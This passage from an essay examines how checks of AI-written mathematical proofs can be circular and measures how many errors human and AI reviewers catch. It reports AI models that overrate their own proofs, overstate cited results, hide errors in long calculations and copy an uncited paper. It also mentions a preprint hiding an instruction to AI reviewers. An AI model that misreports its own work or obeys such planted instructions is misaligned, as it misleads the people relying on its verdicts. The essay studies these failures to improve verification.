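- The person knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify believing it.

He argues that, apart from special cases such as those involving memory loss, no correct theory of justification can allow all three at once. One of his examples is a king who has heard that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders him to describe his conquests, and to invent convincing ones if he has none. The stories may all be true, but the king would have heard such stories whether or not the jester was a seducer.

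Probability gives the same verdict. Evidence changes the odds on a claim by the ratio

P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Roxanne was certain to record a match whether or not the gauge worked, so her likelihood ratio is 1, and even a thousand matches don't change the odds that it works. Suppose she had instead checked a gauge with five marks against a dipstick. A working gauge would match the dipstick 95% of the time, and a broken one, whose needle stops at a random mark, would match 20% of the time. One match would multiply the odds that the gauge works by 4.75, and ten independent matches would multiply them by about 5.8 million.

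Even checking with the dipstick can mislead her. If the gauge's needle has stuck at "full" and she only checks after filling the tank, the two readings will match every time. So a useful test needs both a second source of information and conditions in which a faulty gauge would read differently from a working one.

Wright (2012) discusses a stranger effect, in which evidence supports the premises of a valid argument but lowers the probability of its conclusion. The batch of 1,000 answers from the first worked example shows how this happens. Before the checker gives a verdict, an answer has an 80% chance of being correct and a 4% chance of being a wrong answer that the checker will accept. Once the checker accepts it, the chance that it is correct rises to 94.7%. If the answer is correct, the checker hasn't wrongly accepted it. Yet the chance that the checker hasn't wrongly accepted it has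 fallen from 96% to 94.7%. Someone who reasons from each acceptance to "the answer is correct" and then to "the checker got this one right" is therefore reasoning as Roxanne does, and reaches a conclusion that the acceptance has made slightly less likely.

### Which checks of AI reasoning could have failed

Asking a model whether it is reliable is like asking a possibly dishonest man whether he is honest, as in Reid's example. A developer repeats Roxanne's method when a model writes both the test answers and the answer key, and nobody else checks the key. Any model that answers consistently will score close to 100%. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own comes close to this when it judges itself or a near copy, as some of Kim and colleagues' judges did.

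Rerunning a model on the same question is a better test, because the runs could disagree. Alvin Goldman (1999) replied to scepticism about eyesight by arguing that if our eyes were unreliable at random, they would give us masses of inconsistent beliefs, and we would notice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that systematic errors in eyesight would give no such warning. Rerunning a model can likewise expose random errors, but not the kind of wrong answer that GPT-4o kept repeating in Bradley's experiment.

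Some checks put a model at real risk of failing. When MathArena's testers asked for proofs of false statements, they knew without asking the model which response would be wrong. Planting errors in sound proofs tests a reviewer model in the same way, if the errors resemble those that occur in practice.

A model's proof can also fail a kernel's check, since the kernel rejects any step that breaks its rules. This test of the proof isn't circular, because the model that wrote it has no part in the verdict, but it doesn't test the kernel. If every proof a kernel accepted counted as a success, a faulty kernel would have a perfect record. Running the same proofs through a second kernel does test the first, because the two could disagree, and so does giving the first kernel proofs that are known to be invalid.

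Using a source to examine itself can sometimes be useful. *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) distinguishes bootstrapping from self-verification, in which a source vouches for itself. It argues, with qualifications, that there is nothing especially wrong with using a questionable source to evaluate its own reliability. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* gives the example of a witness who provides a rich body of testimony. A listener can learn something about the witness by examining that testimony critically, whereas "I am reliable" gives the listener nothing to examine. For the same reason, a 40-page proof gives a reader far more chances to find a contradiction than a model's statement that it is 99% confident.

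### Replies to the sceptic

Reliabilists reply that a source can give us knowledge if it is reliable, even if we haven't shown that it is. Alston supported this with a regress argument of his own. Suppose that seeing a tree justifies my belief that it is there only if I am also justified in thinking that my eyesight is reliable. By the same reasoning, seeing the tree and having that extra justification wouldn't be enough either. I would also need a justified belief that this combination is reliable, and so on. If we have to stop requiring further justification at some point, we may as well stop at seeing the tree. On this view, a track record gathered using perception can justify trust in perception, although it can't convince someone who doubts perception entirely.

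Alston later recognized that this offers little reassurance, because crystal-ball gazers can also say that if their method is reliable, its own record proves it. An argument that works only if a source is reliable can't help someone decide which of two sources is reliable. *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure* goes further, arguing that circular arguments never pass justification from their premises to their conclusion and that the reliabilist defences fail.

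Michael Bergmann (2004) distinguishes harmful from harmless circularity. If I have a reason to doubt my colour vision, I can't remove the doubt with judgements that depend on my colour vision, because the doubt has already undermined them. If I have no such doubt, relying on a source to learn about itself may be harmless. This distinction fits ordinary life, where few people have reason to think their eyes are failing. It doesn't help much with AI systems, since anyone who has read about their errors has a reason to doubt them. Roxanne's case is also a problem for the distinction, because her method still seems worthless even though she has no doubts about her gauge and simply knows nothing about it.

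A third reply comes from Wittgenstein's last notebooks, published as *On Certainty*, in which he compared some propositions to the hinges of a door, because they must stay fixed for any inquiry to proceed. Crispin Wright (2004) developed this into a theory of entitlement, a right to take something for granted without first earning that right through evidence. On this view, we are entitled to trust perception because we can't investigate anything without doing so, and the regress stops there. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, also answers the bootstrapping problem, and warns that we ask too much of ordinary people if we deny that they can know anything from a source they haven't yet verified.

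Duncan Pritchard (2005) objected that Wright's argument shows that trusting our senses is practical but gives no reason to think they are accurate. A sceptic could accept the whole argument. Even if it works for perception, it is hard to extend to a reviewer model. Nobody can inquire into anything without perception or reasoning, but a journal that stopped using a model could easily ask a mathematician or buy another model. If people are entitled to trust their most basic ways of thinking because they can't do without them, that entitlement doesn't cover tools they can replace.

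Coherence among several sources is the most useful reply in practice. Coherentists hold that beliefs can support one another as parts of a system, with none coming first. Van Cleve objected that this still allows Roxanne's argument, because her beliefs about the gauge and the tank fit together perfectly. His objection holds if coherence means only that the beliefs agree, but it is much less damaging if the agreement has to come from sources that could have disagreed. The gauge, a dipstick, the distance driven and the amount of petrol the tank takes at the next filling could conflict in many ways. When they don't, the best explanation is usually that they are all roughly right.

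Coherence can't satisfy a determined sceptic, because reading the dipstick relies on eyesight and comparing the results relies on reasoning, and the sceptic can doubt both. The sources might also agree because they share an error, as language models often do. But coherence changes the practical question from whether a check rests on something unproved, which every check does, to whether it would probably have caught a faulty system.

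### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, resembles the sceptic's argument. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes a modest amount of arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms.

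The proof turns statements about the system into statements about numbers. Every proof gets a code number, so "this system is consistent" becomes a claim that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. Call the system T and this claim Con(T). The argument then goes:

1. Gödel constructs a sentence G that is true exactly when T does not prove G.
2. If T is consistent, T does not prove G. This is part of his first theorem.
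3. T can carry out the reasoning of step 2 itself, so T proves "if Con(T), then G".
4. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G. By step 2, T would then be inconsistent.

Lean and HOL Light both meet the conditions, so neither can prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so its proof of its own consistency would be no better evidence than Roxanne's record of her gauge.

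A stronger system can prove a weaker one consistent. In *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light*, John Harrison (2006) used HOL Light to prove the consistency of its own logic without the axiom of infinity. He also proved the full logic consistent, but only after adding a new axiom. A system that assumes more will hardly reassure someone who doubts the original. Proving the stronger system consistent would then require a still stronger one, and so on without end, as in the problem of the criterion.

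Gödel's theorem concerns only whether a system can prove its own consistency. It does not imply that Lean's axioms are doubtful or that any particular theorem is uncertain, and it does not rule out other evidence for the axioms, such as the decades in which mathematicians have used similar ones without finding a contradiction. People can still look for bugs in a kernel's code, which are the main practical worry, and prove that the code follows its stated rules. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer human reviewers, since they have no proof of their own consistency either.

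Comparing two proof-checking kernels that apply the same rules can expose bugs in either one, but it can't show that the rules are consistent. If the rules were inconsistent, both kernels could apply them correctly and still accept a proof of 0 = 1.

### Trusting computers without following them

Referees could not follow all of the mathematician Hales's calculations, and philosophers had been arguing about such cases since the 1970s. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using more computer calculation than a person could read. Thomas Tymoczko (1979) argued that this brought something like an experiment into mathematics, because belief in the theorem now depended on evidence that a machine had worked properly.

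Tyler Burge's *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) defended the more generous view that someone who learns a theorem from a machine's proof can know it without first gathering evidence about the machine. Burge had argued earlier that people may accept an intelligible statement that someone presents as true, unless they have a stronger reason not to, because otherwise nobody could learn anything from conversation. The 1998 paper extended this default trust to computers.

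The principle allows stronger reasons to override default trust, and language models provide plenty. They write intelligible statements, presented as true, whether or not they have a sound argument. Most of the Erdős solutions that passed Aletheia's own verifier were fundamentally flawed. A record like that cancels a reader's default trust, so the reader then needs evidence about the system. Burge's view is more plausible for the output of proof assistants, which have no comparable record of failure.

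A different approach comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. Scientists trust simulations of climates and galaxies although nobody can follow every step, a condition that philosophers call epistemic opacity. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that people are right to trust the results when the simulation is a reliable process, a view they call computational reliabilism. They discuss four sources for it:

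- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations properly and whether its results fit the world
- robustness analysis, which tests whether the results survive changes in the model's assumptions
- the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the view from simulations to algorithms. The view is externalist, meaning that whether someone is justified can depend on facts they are unaware of. This makes it attractive for AI, because developers can't explain most of what happens inside a large model, and the theory doesn't require them to.

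The four sources differ in how well they avoid Roxanne's mistake. A system can clearly fail validation against the world. A history of successes counts only if someone other than the system decided what was a success, and if the history also includes failures, as Durán and Formanek's does. Robustness tests can miss an error that every version of a model shares. Experts can spot an absurd result, but if no expert has understood a proof, their confidence in it may rest on the same record of success that it was supposed to support.

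Computational reliabilism also inherits a difficulty that Alston called thorny. It judges a belief by the reliability of the kind of process that produced it, but any such process belongs to many kinds at once. The process behind a model's proof could be classified as GPT-5, as GPT-5 working on olympiad problems, or as GPT-5 working on combinatorics problems with a certain prompt. Each kind may have a different error rate, and the theory gives no rule for choosing which rate determines whether a reader is justified in accepting the proof.

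John Symons and Ramón Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, reject the idea that the default trust people give each other in conversation is enough for science. They want trust in a simulation to rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory. Durán and Formanek's four sources include much of this, so the two views differ little in practice when a laboratory has done the work. They differ more when two laboratories use the same reliable model and only one has tested it. A strict reliabilist would say that both are justified in accepting its results. On Symons and Alvarado's standard, the laboratory that hasn't tested the model is not justified, and is only lucky that the model is reliable.

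## How many errors human reviewers catch

A check's practical value depends on whether it would probably have caught a fault. Researchers have tested this in human peer review by sending referees faulty papers and counting the faults they reported.

### What referees check

A journal editor usually sends a manuscript to two or three specialists, called referees, who write reports and recommend that the journal accept, revise or reject it. Most are unpaid. A referee for an experiment reads the authors' account of it but rarely sees the raw data or repeats any of the work. A referee for a mathematical proof could check every line, because the whole argument is on the page, but many concentrate on the surprising steps and trust the author on the rest. Some referees now have a language model read the manuscript for them. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a preprint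 with a hidden instruction to such models in a figure.

Reviewers have had a reason to trust authors, who lose standing when their papers turn out to be wrong. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, says in *AI in math* (Vels, 2026) that reviewers used to leave accuracy largely to the author, so they could concentrate on a paper's quality and relevance. Making every article free of errors would take much more thorough reviewing, and he isn't sure reviewers will do it.

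How well peer review works depends on the authors. If more of the submissions are faulty, more of the accepted papers will be too, even if the referees work as before.

### Experiments with planted errors

The best-known experiments come from medical journals. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues made up a trial of the drug propranolol for migraine, put 23 errors into the manuscript, and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted. Reviewers did not find more of the weaknesses when the authors' names were hidden or when they had to sign their reports.

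The largest of the three studies was *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008). Sara Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to a face-to-face workshop, a self-taught course or no training, and sent them three faulty papers during the study.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Errors planted | Average share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
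| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major, 13 minor | 34% of major errors |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 (of 420 asked) | 8 weaknesses | about 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 assigned | 9 major, 5 minor in each of three papers | 29%, 30% and 33% of major errors |

Training made only a slight difference.

Reviewers could miss many of the errors and still reject the paper. Of the 199 reviewers in Baxt's experiment who made a recommendation, 117 wanted to reject the paper, 67 wanted revisions and only 15 would have accepted it as it stood. A reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list nine more. But that does not easily explain why 68% of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions.

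Even if three referees each reported 30% of errors independently, 34% of errors would go unreported. The real share is probably higher, because some errors are harder than others for every referee to spot. In Schroter's papers, reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flawed way of allocating patients to treatments.

The experiments are old and concern flaws in the design and analysis of medical studies, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold for mathematical proofs. Their general finding fits more recent evidence from published papers. According to Retraction Watch, an audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University found that about one in 277 papers indexed in PubMed in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The rise probably reflects more invented references in submissions rather than less careful refereeing,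 but in these papers either nobody looked up the reference, which takes a minute, or nobody acted on the result.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

In 2014, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same 166 submissions. They disagreed on 43 of them, about a quarter. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, by Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues, describes a repeat with 882 submissions, where the committees disagreed on 23%. In both years, rerunning the process would have changed roughly half of the list of accepted papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of submissions at random would disagree on 37.5%, so the real committees did only somewhat better than chance.

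If every paper had one right verdict, one committee would be wrong in each disagreement, so 23% disagreement would mean an average error rate of at least 11.5%. The experiment sets no useful upper limit, because it counts as agreement when both committees miss the same flaw.

NeurIPS papers also have no single right verdict, because the committees were choosing the best papers for a selective conference and could disagree about whether a result was interesting while both thinking it was correct. The experiments are therefore good evidence that acceptance depends partly on luck, but almost no evidence of how many errors reviewers find, which can only be measured if the experimenter knows where the errors are.

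### Fluent writing as a lost signal

Referees also judge a manuscript by how it reads. Terence Tao said in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, and would emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal."

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of unsound manuscripts are badly written, compared with 10% of sound ones. Good writing then multiplies the odds that a manuscript is sound by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and bad writing divides them by six. If a model writes up sound and unsound arguments equally well, the referee loses this evidence, because good writing no longer changes the odds. A referee who still treats good writing as a sign of soundness will accept more faulty work than before.

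Bad writing is also a less reliable sign of a bad proof than it used to be. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of October 2026 include many whose results OpenAI has proved in Lean, but the quality of the writing varies widely. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some as AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Deleting unreadable proofs was sensible when people wrote them, but it could now mean discarding a correct theorem.

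Experts have started to learn where else to look for errors. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, has seen models cite a published result as stronger than it is, and bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Human referees are least inclined to check for errors in these places.

### Expert verdicts on AI proofs

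The most careful expert grading of AI proofs comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not yet published. For the second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) gave ten problems to four systems and received 39 solutions. Thirty specialists met at Harvard in June to grade them. Two or three referees reviewed each solution without being told which system had written it.

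The referees sorted solutions into four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. A proof with a gap passed with minor revisions if the referees would trust a competent mathematician to fix the gap without checking the repair themselves. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The best system solved six or seven, depending on borderline verdicts, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

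The referees often found that solutions explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. One solution to a probability problem relied on a lemma presented as a consequence of published work. The lemma did not seem to appear in the cited sources, and the referees found a counterexample to it. In places, a solution to a geometry problem followed a paper by Richard Schwartz line by line, including its labels, without citing it. Reviewers would easily spot the overlap if they knew Schwartz's paper, but would otherwise have almost no chance of noticing it.

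These referees worked in unusually good conditions. The organisers paid them, chose them for each problem and brought them together for two days, whereas refereeing an ordinary proof can take half a year or more. Their reports compare the AI proofs with the human solutions, so the referees also had a correct proof to check each attempt against. Even so, Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task". Nobody planted errors in the proofs, so the results show how well the AI systems did but not what share of errors the referees missed.

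The third batch, released in October 2026, made that reading part of the score. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that an incorrect proof could receive a negative mark, while a blank answer scored zero. If a wrong proof loses as many points as a right one gains, a system should submit a proof only when the proof is more likely right than wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results for the five systems. ProofCouncil, which combines several companies' models, got nine of the ten problems right, and GPT-6 Astra got seven. A system called Siege, built on Claude Opus 5.5, got only three right but declined to answer five, so the referees had five fewer proofs to read. The gains since June are hard to measure because both the problems and the scoring changed.

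Experts have been less impressed by AI agents' open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a rate. Researchers may also favour their own approach to a question, though they are best placed to notice that an experiment doesn't answer it.

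### Verdicts that changed

*First Proof* (2026), which introduced the project's first ten problems, set no formal grading scheme, and early verdicts changed. OpenAI first claimed that an internal model had solved six of the problems, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one solution, The Sociable reported. The company then said that at least five were likely correct and that one it had previously accepted was wrong, according to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*. In the organisers' own trials, public models had produced confidently worded proofs for all ten problems, but only two passed expert review.

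In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's open problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). A referee who checked every line of the proofs would not have caught the error, because the false claim was about who had solved the problems first.

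### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A model can produce papers faster than even excellent referees can read them. OpenAI gave its internal model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average published result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

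In First Proof, 30 referees spent two days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, reading all 722 manuscripts would take roughly 1,100 days, or five years of one person's work. Mathematicians could manage that by sharing the work, but each manuscript needs a reader who knows the subject, and no human solution exists to compare it with. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts overwhelming. Vaishnavi Sundararajan objected in The Indian Express to leaving researchers to check it all unpaid.

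On 7 October, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over the sign error and revised 14 others, repairing proofs in some and correcting statements in others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the share with faults may be higher, since nobody had read most of the collection closely in a day.

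Lean provides the firmest confirmation. By OpenAI's count, 300 of the 719 remaining results have Lean proofs. But in November Kevin Buzzard looked at 290 theorems that came with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026). One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its Lean code proves an intermediate result. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. In about 250 of the cases Buzzard looked at, the code at least states the main theorem.

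The rest depend on ordinary reading. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

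Mathematicians could estimate how many errors remain without reading everything, by having two people separately check the same sample of manuscripts. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second reader caught half of the first reader's errors. If their misses are independent, she probably caught about half of all the errors, so the total is about 20. Together they found 16, which leaves about four. If both readers tend to overlook the same subtle gaps, the true number is higher.

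One long proof can cause the same trouble as hundreds of short ones. On 26 October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI gave the proof to five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. Other mathematicians had nothing to referee until the physicists released something.

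### The Leiden Declaration

In June 2026, an international group of mathematicians responded to the spread of AI-written work with the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which Tao signed. According to Vels's summary, the declaration calls on researchers to be open about when and how they used AI, cite their sources carefully, and ensure that a person always takes final responsibility for a result. It also calls for stricter guidelines from universities, journals and funders, and for governments to provide public alternatives to commercial AI systems and place tighter requirements on the industry, but it does not call for a ban.

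Naming a responsible person would restore some of the assurance referees used to rely on, since that person would have a reputation to lose, but only if the person had read the proof. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers, and a signature on 722 of them would be weak evidence that the signer had read them. Alex Townsend of Cornell University makes a more practical suggestion in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts verified in Lean first. Referees would then have had fewer manuscripts to start with and could have concentrated on what the theorems meant.

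### Review after publication

Defenders of peer review reply that refereeing is only the first stage. Other researchers then use the result, try to extend it or repeat the experiment, and eventually run into problems if it is false. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis meant this longer process when they described proof as social.

The clearest evidence for this comes from organised attempts to repeat published experiments. For *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 peer-reviewed psychology studies. 97% of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, compared with 36% of the repeats. A failed repeat doesn't prove that the original reasoning was faulty, since the first result may have been a fluke or the conditions may have differed. But the project raised doubts about far more findings than the journals'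 referees had, and it took a large team years to complete.

Citation alone is a weaker test. In September 2024, *Science* published a study of a chatbot that argued people out of conspiracy theories. Retraction Watch reports that the study won a major prize and collected 192 citations, but its own authors found the inconsistencies in its data. They say a reanalysis supports the original findings.

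Errors in mathematics can also go uncorrected for a long time. An influential 1996 paper claimed that a certain object could not exist. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians came to think the paper was wrong only after AI helped find the object about 30 years later. The paper's influence had probably delayed the discovery of the error by discouraging people from looking for the object.

Reuse can also spread an error before anyone finds it, as it did among OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts. And later readers choose which manuscripts to read. Buzzard looked through 30 of them in his field, number theory, and thought only seven were relevant. If other specialists are as selective, mathematicians will examine the important claims many times and leave most of the collection unread.

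## How many errors AI reviewers catch

Specialists may not read most of OpenAI's manuscripts, but a reviewer model can read every page of them all. This helps only if the model misses few errors and doesn't report so many false ones that someone has to spend weeks ruling them out.

### Kinds of reviewer model

The simplest reviewer model judges only the final answer. If it has an answer key, it checks whether the answer matches, counting equivalent forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same. Without a key, it has to work out the answer itself, so it tends to accept wrong answers that it would also have given. In either case, it would accept a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning, such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6s.

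A step judge assesses each line of a solution. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a well-known one for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps. It estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the whole solution, so 20 steps at 98% each score 67%. The team had it choose among 1,860 attempts at each problem in a test set. Its choice had the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a judge trained only on final answers. But a step judge can pass an incomplete proof, such as a proof by cases that leaves out a case, because every line that remains may be true.

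A critic's objection is easier to check when it is specific. "This proof is wrong" leaves the reader to search the whole proof, while "line 14 divides by x − y, which is zero when x = y" takes a minute to check. But writing the objection can be harder than sensing that something is wrong. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that even large models may know something relevant about a flaw but leave it out of their critique.

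A critic can also object to things that aren't wrong. To address this, DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025) used a second model to check the objections.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 checks its own objections

Shao and colleagues began with 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs, and experts scored a sample of them 1, 0.5 or 0. The reviewer model then learned to predict those scores, with a reward of

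1 − |reviewer's score − expert's score|

This reward does not depend on whether the reported faults are real, so the team trained the second model to judge that, using experts' grades of the reviews. They then multiplied the reviewer's reward by the second model's score, which left very little reward for a correct verdict backed by an invented fault.

The team next used the reviewer to train a model that writes proofs. When they asked this writer for a proof and an assessment of it in one go, it tended to call its work correct even where the separate reviewer easily found flaws. So they rewarded it for both jobs:

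reward = 0.76 × (reviewer's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (score for the writer's own assessment)

A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the writer accurately explains what is wrong with it, and nothing if the writer claims it is perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the writer does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes.

As the writer improved, its proofs took experts longer to mark. The team switched to labels that the models produced themselves:

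1. The reviewer assesses the same proof many times.
2. Whenever a review reports a fault, the second model examines the report several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough confirmed reviews agree on the lowest score that any review gave, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault survives, the proof counts as correct.

These labels entirely replaced the experts' marks in the last two rounds of training. The second step is fairly safe because confirming a fault that someone has pointed out is usually easier than finding it. The fourth step is riskier because it labels work correct when no objection has been confirmed, and repeated runs of one model can all miss the same gap. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in their quality checks.

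The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. When it didn't fully solve a problem, the writer usually identified the real gaps in its proof. Its proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 reviews. These results are encouraging, but a couple of dozen contest problems are far too few to establish a low miss rate.

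### Measured misses and false alarms

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) contains human verdicts on more than 5,000 proofs written by models. The best off-the-shelf reviewer tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the right verdict on about 85% of proofs, compared with about 90% for a human grader. Accuracy alone doesn't show how the mistakes divide between misses (incorrect proofs accepted) and false alarms (correct proofs rejected). If both rates were 15%, an acceptance would multiply the odds that a proof is correct by 5.7, slightly better than the checker in the first worked example.

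*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, October 2025) is a stricter test because the checker has to judge individual steps. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking the steps in leading models' answers to recent, difficult mathematics problems. The researchers then tested 29 step judges and critics on those steps. With a few exceptions, models with publicly available weights did worse than commercial ones.

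In *FindTheFlaws* (March 2025), Gabriel Recchia and colleagues assembled long solutions in medicine, science, coding, mathematics and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed each solution or marked where its reasoning failed. How well AI models caught the errors varied widely by model and subject, and experts did better than the best model on some of the datasets.

Errors in published papers are harder to find. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Guijin Son and colleagues, May 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of them, but only 6.1% of the faults it reported matched a known error. At those rates, a reader would have to check roughly 315 reports to find 19 known errors. If each report took 20 minutes to check, finding each error would take more than five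 hours.

It is unfair to the model to compare its higher miss rate with that of the *BMJ* reviewers, who reported about 30% of the major errors planted in their papers. SPOT's errors had all been published, so they are mostly errors that referees had already missed. A model that catches a fifth of those would add something to peer review even if it did no better than a referee on a new manuscript. The low match rate is also hard to interpret, because a paper with one known error may contain others that nobody has corrected.

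*To Err Is Human*, by Federico Bianchi and colleagues (December 2025), avoids that second difficulty. They had a checker based on GPT-5 look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as errors in formulas, calculations and tables, and asked experts to check 316 of the mistakes it reported. The experts confirmed 263, or 83.2%, though most were fairly minor. GPT-5 is a better model than o3, but the two teams also counted differently. Son's team required a match with a listed error, while Bianchi's experts accepted any real mistake. The confirmation rate also doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed.

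These tests all date from 2025, so their results don't cover the models of late 2026, which are much better at mathematics. Today's reviewers would probably miss fewer of the same errors. But the models that write the proofs have improved too, and their errors may now be harder to find.

### Harder problems, stronger writers, stronger checkers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated these influences. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both writer and checker. Every model answered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 general knowledge questions and 901 exercises in reasoning about text, 64 times each. They called a problem hard if the models as a group rarely solved it, and a model strong if it often solved problems. The checkers saw eight answers from each batch of 64, four of them wrong where possible.

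As problems got harder, the checkers became steadily more likely to reject correct answers, but the rate at which they missed errors followed no clear trend. These false alarms sometimes happen because a checker tries to solve the problem itself, gets it wrong, and rejects a correct solution that disagrees with its own. Zhou and colleagues searched the checkers' reasoning behind false alarms for such mistakes.

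Checkers caught the errors of weak models much more easily than those of strong ones, but their acceptance of correct answers rose only slightly as the model writing the answers improved. A weak model may make obvious arithmetic mistakes, but when a strong model goes wrong, it has usually got most things right, and the remaining mistake also looks right to a checker.

An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose a weak writer gets 500 of 1,000 answers right, and a checker misses 20% of its errors and rejects 10% of its correct answers. The checker accepts 450 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, so 18% of what it accepts is wrong. A strong writer gets 800 right, but the same checker misses 60% of its subtler errors. It accepts 720 correct answers and 120 wrong ones, so 14% is wrong. Checking cuts the strong writer's lead from 30 percentage points to about four.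 Zhou and colleagues found a similar narrowing when GPT-4o checked two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The gap between the smaller and the larger model shrank by 75.7%.

Models that are better at solving problems are generally better at checking solutions. On easy problems, though, extra solving ability made no difference to checking. On problems of medium difficulty, checking improved steadily with solving ability, and on hard ones the relationship had a threshold. When the model writing the solutions was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o was no more useful as a checker than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much.

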